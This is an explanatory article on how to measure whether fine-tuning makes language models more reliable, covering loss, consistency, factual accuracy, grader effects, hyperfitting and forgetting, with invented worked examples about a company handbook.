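# Measuring whether fine-tuned language models become more reliable: loss, consistency and factual accuracy

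## What fine-tuning changes and what "more reliable" can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of writing. Usually they then fine-tune it, which means training it again on far less material for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or answering questions about one company's products. Developers often report that the fine-tuned model is more reliable, citing a lower loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts a reference text), answers that vary less from run to run, or a higher score on a test of facts. These numbers measure different things, and one can improve while another gets worse.

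An invented example helps to separate these meanings of "more reliable". Suppose a company fine-tunes a question-answering model on its internal documents so that staff can ask it about the rules. An employee asks how many days they have to file a travel claim. The current handbook says 30, but an older edition that is still in the document folder says 60.

### How a model produces an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and no step checks whether the answer is true. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of asking a model who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" should be a very likely next token, and once it has been added to the text, "Darwin" becomes the most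 probable next token.

A model's output depends a good deal on the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Unrestricted sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Nucleus (top-p) sampling draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show how each rule continues "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 gives a remark about architecture.

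Temperature, written T, adjusts how adventurous the sampling is. If the model assigns token w a raw score s(w), then

$$P_T(w)=\frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'}e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 moves probability towards tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 moves it towards rare ones (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). Suppose the company's model gives "30" a probability of 0.6, "60" a probability of 0.3 and "90" a probability of 0.1. These become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The company could therefore make the answer much steadier by lowering the temperature, without fine-tuning, but the steady answer would be wrong if "60" were the most likely token.

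Even setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to hardware and server conditions, such as floating-point rounding or the number of other requests a server is handling at the same time.

### What each kind of fine-tuning optimises

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output probabilities. The natural baseline is the starting model, which is the same model immediately before that fine-tuning. The method determines what the training pushes the model towards.

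Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers that somebody has already written. It raises the probability of each token in those answers, which lowers the loss on them. The most common case is instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as continuing a model's training on instructions paired with appropriate responses. Because the objective is to imitate the given answers, if the company's training set contains the old handbook page, SFT raises the probability of "60 days" just as it would if that were true.

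Preference optimisation starts from judgements about which answers are better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) the data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training widens the margin

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ the starting model, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Methods of this family take their training steps directly on the preference data, writes Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and skip the separate model of human preferences that earlier pipelines needed. The related method KTO needs only single answers with a label of good or bad. All of this optimises what the judges liked. A judge who doesn't open the handbook may well prefer a fluent "60 days" to a hesitant "30 days, I think".

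In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks the answer against a key, or from a second model trained on human comparisons. The second approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model; *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains this penalty and how DPO follows from the same goal. Many models go through several stages of training. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, lecture slides from Georgia Tech list 13,000 written examples for SFT, 33,000 human comparisons and 31,000 prompts for RL. People rated the outputs more highly after training, but scores on some standard tests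 fell slightly.

RL can also narrow the range of outputs a model produces, so it may never get right a question that it used to get right once in thirty attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT raised the chance of success on a single try but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 tries would succeed. In the same paper's experiments, RL without prior SFT raised both, so the narrowing isn't inevitable.

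### Five things "reliable" can mean

Suppose the company fine-tunes its model and the loss on held-back handbook pages falls. Asked the travel question ten times, the model now answers "60 days" every time, where it used to give a mixture of answers. The share of correct answers on 200 test questions rises from 55% to 70%. All three improvements are real, but the loss may have fallen largely because the model picked up the handbook's phrasing, and the consistent "60 days" answer is wrong. The factual score is an average, so it can rise even though an employee who trusts that answer and files on day 45 will be late.

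In everyday use, "reliable" covers more than loss, consistency and factual accuracy. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare a model with a reliable coworker: someone who gets the same job right every time, copes when conditions aren't perfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. They based these four dimensions of reliability on ideas that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

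| Sense of "reliable" | Dimension in Rabanser and colleagues | A check in the travel-claim example |
|---|---|---|
| Being right | None: this is accuracy | Is the answer 30 days? |
| Giving the same answer again | Consistency | Ask the identical question ten times |
| Withstanding rewording | Robustness | Ask for "the deadline for claiming my train fare" |
| Knowing when it may be wrong | Predictability | Is stated confidence lower on wrong answers than on right ones? |
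| Failing without serious harm | Safety | Does the error cost a phone call or the whole claim? |

Rabanser and colleagues built the framework for agents, by which they mean systems in which a model calls tools and takes several steps towards a goal, so its twelve metrics cover more than the table shows. For example, consistency also includes whether an agent takes similar steps and spends similar amounts of money each time, and robustness includes how well it handles tool failures and changed data formats.

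Reliability is kept separate from accuracy because, in the words of Rabanser and colleagues, accuracy concerns the rate of failures and reliability their nature. For example, two agents might both succeed 60% of the time, but one always solves the same 60% of tasks while the other has a 60% chance on every task. A company can work around the first agent's failures by sending the tasks it always fails to a person, but it can't do this with the second agent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) draws the same contrast between two models with an average accuracy of 50%, one of which solves more problems overall while the other solves fewer but more consistently.

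One objection is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is never wrong, but answer that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, which seems right. A more serious worry for anyone using the framework to judge fine-tuning is that a model can score well on these dimensions by being consistently wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, explains that an agent that fails a task on every run counts as perfectly consistent on it. Engineers ordinarily treat correctness as part of reliability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim makes sense only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. By that standard, a model that wrongly answers "60 days" ten times out of ten has failed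 ten times. The two usages are compatible as long as the four dimensions are always reported alongside accuracy, as Rabanser and colleagues also recommend.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues applied their metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, leaving out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail or changed the data format. The agents rated their own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing.

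Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. (The February 2026 preprint, which covered 14 models over 18 months, had reached much the same conclusion. The final version corrected the consistency formula and blocked several ways for agents to find GAIA's answers.) The match between confidence and success improved noticeably, as did compliance with rules, but consistency improved little.

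Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability score of 0.81 out of 1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.89 for the successor, GPT-5.5. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

The word "lags" needs some caution because accuracy and the reliability score are on different scales, so a point on one isn't worth a point on the other. The overall score also averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and parts of robustness were already close to their maximum, with little left to gain. Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their early results would reach full reliability in three years, though they expect each further step to be as hard as the one before. The separate dimensions are more informative than the average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial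 Services* (2026), a testing scheme that draws on these metrics, does not merge them and calls for testers to set minimum results before the runs begin.

More importantly, the study compares finished products, so it doesn't test fine-tuning. Successive releases can differ in size, original training data and every later training stage at once, mostly without public documentation. No difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 can therefore be credited to a particular round of fine-tuning. Rabanser and colleagues list whether fine-tuning can improve reliability among their open questions. Their result does weaken the case for inferring reliability from accuracy, but it can't show what the company's own training run did.

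### What a before-and-after comparison must hold fixed

For that, the company has to test the fine-tuned model against its starting model, using the same questions, prompt, decoding settings and grader (the person or program that marks the answers).

Both models should answer the same questions, none of which should appear in the fine-tuning data, and the answer key has to be correct. If someone compiled the key from the old handbook, "60 days" would count as correct, and a model that had become less accurate would appear to have improved.

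The prompt includes any hidden instructions and any documents that the software adds. Giving both models the same prompt can still make the comparison unfair if the starting model is a raw base model, one with no instruction tuning. Such a model generates plausible text, as *Position* (2025) points out, and may continue a question with a wrong answer followed by a teacher's explanation of why it is wrong. Part of the gain from fine-tuning then comes from the model starting to answer questions.

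Decoding settings alone can create or hide a difference between a starting model and its fine-tuned version. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a higher temperature or a wider nucleus improved RL-trained models' success over many tries and offset some of the narrowing that RL had caused. A company that ran its starting model at temperature 1 and its fine-tuned model at 0.2 would probably get steadier answers from the fine-tuned model, regardless of the training's effect.

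The grader is the easiest of the four to get wrong, because using the same one for both models isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, took publicly released pairs of starting models and their RL-trained versions and marked the same stored outputs with different answer extractors, the programs that find the final answer in a longer text. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from RL was 30.6 percentage points with an extractor that reads only answers inside a special box command, and 9.8 points with one that also accepts answers stated in ordinary prose. Each extractor applied the same rules to both models, but the starting model tended to write "The correct answer is B", while the RL model had moved its answers into the box, so the stricter extractor missed many of the starting model's correct answers.

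Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to this change of format, and 77% when independent language models read the outputs instead. The share was close to zero for one 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, but underrating the starting model does seem to be a wider problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after RL, and found starting-model scores well below those published previously. A grader therefore has to recognise a correct answer in whatever form either model writes it. Anyone who has kept both models' outputs can easily check this by marking them again with a second extractor and seeing how much of the gain remains.

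## What training and validation loss measure

Loss is the easiest measure to compare before and after fine-tuning because it doesn't require a grader. Fine-tuning software reports it during training, and a falling curve is often the first evidence that the training is working. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to answers that somebody has already written.

### The formula, worked by hand

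Take a set of questions x with reference answers y, and write y_ij for the jth token of answer i. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define the token-averaged loss as

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j \log p(y_{ij}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<j})$$

Here N is the total number of answer tokens, and p is the probability the model gives the next token of the reference answer, given the question and all reference tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 1 adds 0 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L and ranks models in the same order.

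Suppose the reference answer to the travel question is "You have 30 days", and each word is one token. These are invented probabilities for the company's model before and after fine-tuning:

| Reference token | Probability before | Contribution before | Probability after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| have | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
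| days | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.38 | | 0.25 |

The loss has fallen by about a third because the model has learned how the handbook's answers are worded, but the probability of "30", the one token that matters to the employee, has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4. If the fine-tuned model gives "60" a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding now produces the wrong answer instead of the right one. The formula gives "You" and "30" the same weight, so the loss can fall even when the model gets worse at predicting the fact, as long as it improves enough at predicting the phrasing.

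To compute the loss, the software gives the model the reference answer up to each position (teacher forcing) and reads off the probability the model assigns to the next reference token. When the model generates an answer to a real question, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the answer, an effect the loss doesn't measure.

Training loss is this average over the examples the model trains on. After enough epochs, or full passes through these examples, a large model can reproduce them almost word for word, so a training loss near zero may show only that it has memorised them. Validation loss is the same average over examples that the developers held back from training. If it falls, the model has learned something that carries over to new answers. If it rises while the training loss keeps falling, the usual diagnosis is overfitting,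 which means the model is learning peculiarities of its training examples.

However, the held-back answers normally come from the same source as the training answers. If the company holds back a tenth of its document folder, some of those answers will say "60 days", and the validation loss will fall as the model learns to predict them.

### Which losses can be compared

Developers usually leave the question out of the average, a step known as masking. For example, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compute the loss on response tokens only. Masking can change the loss greatly. In the customer-support dataset that O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) use in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a typical example has about 5,500 tokens of input and 167 tokens of answer. Without masking, the average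 would mostly measure how well the model predicts the input, which makes up about 97% of the tokens.

Losses on different datasets aren't comparable either, since some texts are easier to predict. The four datasets in O'Neill and colleagues differ roughly twentyfold in answer length, and those with longer answers had higher losses. Within each model family, the total number of answer tokens accounted for about 60% of the variation in final loss, while the starting model's loss accounted for almost none. To correct for this, they compare improvements over the starting model, but the choice of dataset still accounted for 69–88% of the variation in improvement. With only four datasets, it's also hard to separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between them.

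Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The same support answers average 167 tokens with the tokenizer of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, and 129 with that of Meta's Llama. Suppose a model from each family gives an answer of average length the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 30. The Qwen model's loss is then 30/167, or 0.18, and the Llama model's is 30/129, or 0.23. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

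A fine-tuned model and its starting model normally share a tokenizer, so their losses are comparable if both are computed on the same held-out answers with the same loss mask.

### Right answers with a high loss

Even then, the comparison depends on how the reference answers are worded. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always writes "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right. But if the reference text words the answer differently, the model's loss is extremely high, because it gave that wording almost no probability. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, will probably have a much lower loss, because it gives some probability to the reference wording.

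As an example with invented numbers, say the reference is "He was born in Paris." The "idk" model might give that whole sentence a probability of one in a billion, which adds 20.7 to the sum in the formula. The hedging model might give it one in a hundred, which adds only 4.6, even if nine out of ten of its answers name the wrong place.

Tian and colleagues wrote about the original training of language models, but SFT minimises the same quantity. The problem is probably milder in fine-tuning when all the reference answers follow one format, because the model soon learns the format and more of the remaining loss then comes from the tokens that carry the content. But log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data still has the lowest average loss. If half of the company's reference answers give "60 days", the ideal model by this measure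 gives that answer half of the time.

### The best evidence for loss

These examples show that loss could mislead, but not how often it does. The strongest evidence in favour of loss comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in 224 configurations. They varied the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and the batch size (the number of examples used to compute each change). They also compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples.

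Each task had its own test, built with the customer. On the leasing task, for example, the score was the share of answers without a critical error. GPT-5.5 graded each model's answers to 200 held-back examples, and the researchers computed the loss on the same 200.

Runs with lower loss tended to score higher. A rank correlation of −1 between loss and score would mean that every run with a lower loss scored higher, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. With model, task and method held fixed, the correlations ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model. Lower loss went with higher scores in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and task. The two exceptions were groups of eight runs whose losses hardly differed. This suggests that loss is useful for detecting a badly chosen learning rate but less useful for ranking runs that all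 went reasonably well.

The relationship didn't hold across model families. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine models before any fine-tuning. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size, but also lower scores. This evidence is more limited because only three of the nine were Llama models.

These correlations come from comparing fine-tuned models with each other. A lower loss is less informative when comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model. Fine-tuning typically cut the loss on the trained task several-fold, and the score on that task rose by 0.32 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 for three of the four tasks. The score on leasing barely changed because the starting models were already good at it. Training on one task also lowered the scores on each of the other three by 0.05 to 0.44, which can't be seen from the loss on the trained task.

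The way the training data was made is another reason to expect a weaker correlation elsewhere. A model drafted each answer, an evaluator graded it and explained its faults, and the model revised it until it passed. The evaluator applied the same criterion that later scored the fine-tuned models. A low loss on the held-back answers therefore means that a model gives high probability to answers that pass the test, and such a model is unlikely to do badly on it. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't independent of the training data. The equivalent for the travel-claim company would be training on answers that somebody had already checked against the current handbook. If it trains on a folder of unchecked documents, it can't count on the same correlation.

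### What happens over more epochs

As an outside check, O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a length limit. When they trained models for one, two, four and eight epochs on the same 5,000 examples, validation loss was lowest at about two epochs in every case, and on the harder tasks it then rose by 40–120%. The task score held steady or kept rising, but IFEval scores fell in about half of the cases, sometimes steeply. With full fine-tuning on the support task, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight, compared with 0.78 for the untuned model.

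The loss thus rose even though the model wasn't getting worse at the task. Its ability to follow instructions did decline at the same time, but the loss didn't measure that decline. In one eight-epoch comparison, a run with a constant learning rate ended with a validation loss of 0.13 and a score of 0.15 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A run with a declining rate ended with a loss of 0.14 and an IFEval score of 0.39.

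This may explain why loss tracked task quality so well in the 224 configurations. All of them stopped after one epoch, before the point where the two diverge. Chang and colleagues found the same divergence by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. In 75 runs, most of them on mathematics, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 percentage points less accurate than the last one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, it was 0.96 points less accurate.

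Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can reduce performance more for agents, whose success depends on a long series of their own actions. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the most successful checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered success by 2.1 to 6.7 points. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Success could keep improving long after the loss began to rise, though it occasionally dropped sharply late in training. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), three runs had similar loss curves, all lowest near step 600. One model was most accurate at step 600, and the other two were most accurate at the end of training, at step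 1,396.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested much heavier repetition by training Olmo3-7B, an open model, on long worked solutions. On mathematics and science tests, 128 epochs on 400 solutions beat one epoch on 51,200 solutions by 12 to 26 points, although more epochs raised validation loss substantially. Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers within the length limit, with 24% finished after one epoch and 89% after 32.

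More surprisingly, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on one mathematics competition and 29.3% on the science test, compared with 37.3% and 23.4% for the model trained on correct solutions. It scored slightly lower on a second mathematics competition. Reasoning can apparently improve as training loss falls, even when the model is learning to reproduce wrong answers.

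Repeating the training data can also make a model worse. With the total number of updates fixed, the smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 29.1% after 8 epochs and 12.4% after 128. From 32 epochs on, its top prediction matched nearly every token of the training answers, so a developer watching only the training loss would have missed the decline.

### When a better score is also misleading

In all these cases, a test of the model's own answers was a better guide than the loss, but the alternative measure has to be a good one. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) examines a project that adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Chinese computer science teaching on a laptop. Over three epochs, validation loss worsened from 1.5587 to 1.5652 and then 1.6216. Character overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers rose from 0.432 to 0.454 over the same epochs, compared with 0.292 for the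 starting model. On these figures alone, the model seems to have been improving and the loss seems to have been misleading.

Zhang and Fan then gave the models 1,359 multiple-choice questions on computer science and AI, after checking that none closely resembled the training data. The model from the end of the three-epoch run had learned to write like the textbook, but it got 68.43% right, compared with 70.86% for the starting model, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.039). Another version had the highest overlap on a set of questions targeting the project's weak points but the lowest accuracy of all ten models, at 67.11%.

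### Accuracy depends on which option comes first

A multiple-choice test of this kind counts an answer as right if the correct option gets the highest probability, however small the margin. Loss depends on how much probability the correct option gets, so accuracy can improve while loss gets worse, or the reverse.

In an invented example, two models answer ten questions with four options each. An overconfident model gives the correct option a probability of 0.99 on seven questions and 0.001 on the other three. Its accuracy is 70% and its loss is 2.08, nearly all of it from the three confident mistakes. A cautious model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on six questions, and on the other four it gives the correct option 0.3 and a wrong one 0.4. Its accuracy is lower, at 60%, but its loss is also lower, at 0.79.

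Zhang and Fan's results look much like this. They computed the loss over the four answer letters, and it fell from 2.03 to 0.86 after the first epoch of fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 70.86% to 68.65%, a drop of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.054). Across all ten models, the three with the highest loss were also the three most accurate, and the starting model had both the highest loss and the highest accuracy.

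Validation loss can also rise while a model gets better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a small language model for 64 epochs on the same text. Once the model began to overfit, it assigned less and less probability to the correct options on multiple-choice tests. But the probability it assigned to the wrong options fell even faster, so the gap between them kept widening while the validation loss rose. This was pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but the same arithmetic applies.

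In pretraining, loss tracks accuracy well enough for researchers to forecast one from the other. But in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted the accuracy of larger models better directly from the amount of computation. Predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy compounded the errors of the two steps.

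### Hyperfitting

Deliberate overfitting provides the most extreme example of loss getting worse while text quality improves. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models for 20 epochs on only 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. People then compared each model's continuation of a new text with the original continuation. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and greedy decoding, the share of continuations rated at least as good as the original rose from 25.6% to 42.9%. Perplexity on the opening passages of those texts also rose, from 36 to 389, equivalent to an increase in loss from about 3.6 to 6.0.

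Much of the improvement came from correcting greedy decoding's tendency to make models repeat themselves. The original model had already reached 38.5% with nucleus sampling, so the gain over a sensible decoding setting was modest. The raters chose the text they preferred and were not asked to check whether it was true.

Hyperfitted models have such a high loss because they put nearly all their probability on one token. In an example from Carlsson and colleagues, a news text contains the words "Manchester City". After "Manchester", the original Llama model gives "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%, while the hyperfitted model gives "United" 92.8% and "City" 2.0%. This raises the loss on "City" from 1.56 to 3.91, but with greedy decoding both models would have written "United".

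More concentrated predictions alone can't explain why hyperfitting improves the text. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether hyperfitting amounts to lowering the temperature. They lowered the temperature of the original TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to about 0.59, which made its predictions as concentrated as the hyperfitted version's. The share of distinct tokens in its text stayed at 0.40, whereas the hyperfitted model reached 0.68. Hyperfitting also changes how tokens are ranked by probability, which lowering the temperature doesn't do. The two models had the same most probable token only 57% of the time, and about one in eight of the hyperfitted model's choices came from outside the original model's top ten.

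Li and colleagues also tried adding a fixed bonus to the tokens that hyperfitting promotes most, but this didn't reproduce the effect, so the reordering must depend on the context. They traced the reordering mainly to the model's last layer and got similar results by training only the last five layers. Hyperfitting therefore raises the loss by concentrating probability and makes the text less repetitive by reordering tokens. During their training run, perplexity on held-back text rose sharply, while the share of its tokens that the model's top choice got wrong stayed fairly stable.

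### Loss curves offered as evidence of accuracy

Some papers present loss curves as if they showed accuracy. In *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on about 2,000 conversations between psychiatrists and patients, and describe the result as part of a "highly accurate diagnostic system". One part of their evaluation is meant to measure how much fine-tuning improved diagnostic accuracy, but it reports only the training and validation loss of one model, Llama-3. They read the narrow gap between the curves as a sign that the model generalises "without overfitting", but in the next paragraph they say that validation loss above training loss suggests "signs of overfitting".

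Llama-3's validation curve fell and then levelled off, which shows that the model had become better at predicting the held-back diagnostic write-ups. Most of the tokens in those write-ups aren't the name of a disorder, since each includes several sentences of reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The curve doesn't measure how many patients would get the right diagnosis.

The rest of the evaluation doesn't show whether the models diagnose accurately either. Bandara and colleagues set aside a sixth of their records, more than 300 conversations, for testing but report no accuracy figure for them. They print example conversations covering six disorders, with each model's output before and after fine-tuning. In these examples the starting models had already named the right disorder, or something very close to it, in long and hedged answers. Fine-tuning mostly made the answers shorter and added the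 official diagnostic code. The example about post-traumatic stress disorder also appears word for word as the paper's illustration of its training format, so the models may have trained on it. Even so, the fine-tuned Qwen2 model answered "Unknown" to it. The system may well be accurate, but to show it, the researchers would need to count how many of the test records the models diagnose correctly before and after fine-tuning.

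### Why the loss in preference optimisation and RL is a different quantity

So far, "loss" has meant the average negative log-probability of a reference text. Software for preference optimisation and RL uses the same label for a different quantity.

In DPO, the loss for one pair of answers depends on the margin from the previous section, here called m, by which training has favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. In the form that Tian and colleagues give,

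$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where β is a constant that controls how strongly the training holds the model close to its starting point. Before the first update the model is identical to its starting model, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69, whether the model is excellent or useless.

The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −20, and training lowers the preferred answer to −25 and the rejected one to −45. The margin is then 20, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model is about 150 times less likely to write the preferred answer. The loss fell because the rejected answer's probability dropped even more, and neither figure shows where the lost probability went.

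RL has no reference answers at all. A common type of software has the model write several answers to a question, then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score to get an advantage A. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and some safeguards, the loss for K answers is

$$L_{\text{RL}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k\,r_k$$

where r is the probability of the answer under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. At the first update after the model has written its answers, every r is 1. The advantages add up to zero by construction, so the loss is zero too, whether the model gets one answer in ten right or nine. It returns to zero with each fresh batch of answers, so even a successful run needn't produce a falling curve. Developers using RL watch the average score instead.

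## How loss can fall while the model forgets facts it knew

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, training on one task damaged performance on others, but the loss on the trained task didn't show it. A model can lose individual facts in the same way, because every update changes weights that it also uses for other questions. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the travel-claim company's model could name the capital of every country where the company has an office. The handbook doesn't mention capitals, so the loss on handbook pages won't show whether fine-tuning has damaged that knowledge.

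To detect forgetting, a tester has to find out which facts the model can state correctly before fine-tuning, keep some of them out of the fine-tuning data, and test the model on those facts again afterwards.

### Sorting facts by what the starting model knows

A model may answer a question correctly with one prompt and wrongly with another, so a single answer doesn't establish what it knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore sampled many answers, a procedure they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short factual questions such as "Where was X born?", and started with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google.

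Each prompt began with four solved questions of the same type. The researchers drew ten such sets of four, and for each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, making 170 answers per question. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
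|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

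Exact matching is strict, but it seems adequate here. When the researchers checked 100 answers that had failed to match, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 were paraphrases of the reference answer or differed from it in how specific they were. The results also support the Unknown label, since none of the fine-tuned models in their comparison of categories got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

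Asking each question several times also helps testers avoid mistaking random variation for forgetting. Suppose a tester asks every question once and keeps those the model got right. If the model answers a question correctly half the time, that question has a 50% chance of being kept, and the model then has a 50% chance of getting it wrong on the retest. The test would therefore appear to show forgetting whether or not the model had been fine-tuned.

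### Learning new facts lowers accuracy on old ones

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions with different proportions of Unknown facts. They trained a model on each set for 50 epochs, by which point it answered every training question correctly. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew.

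The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three categories together). Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had fitted most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. It then declined as the model learned the rest. The researchers described the relationship with a linear regression:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\beta_0+\beta_{kn}\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|}+\beta_{unk}\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

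Here |D| is the number of training examples, and N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has fitted so far. The estimated coefficients were β₀ = 36.9, β_kn = 7.3 and β_unk = −8.3, and the equation accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86).

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the equation predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 0.5 × 7.3, or about 40.6%, once the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones. Fitting the Unknown half as well lowers the prediction by 0.5 × 8.3, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 epochs, so the predicted drop is the right size, but the predicted levels are about two and a half points too low.

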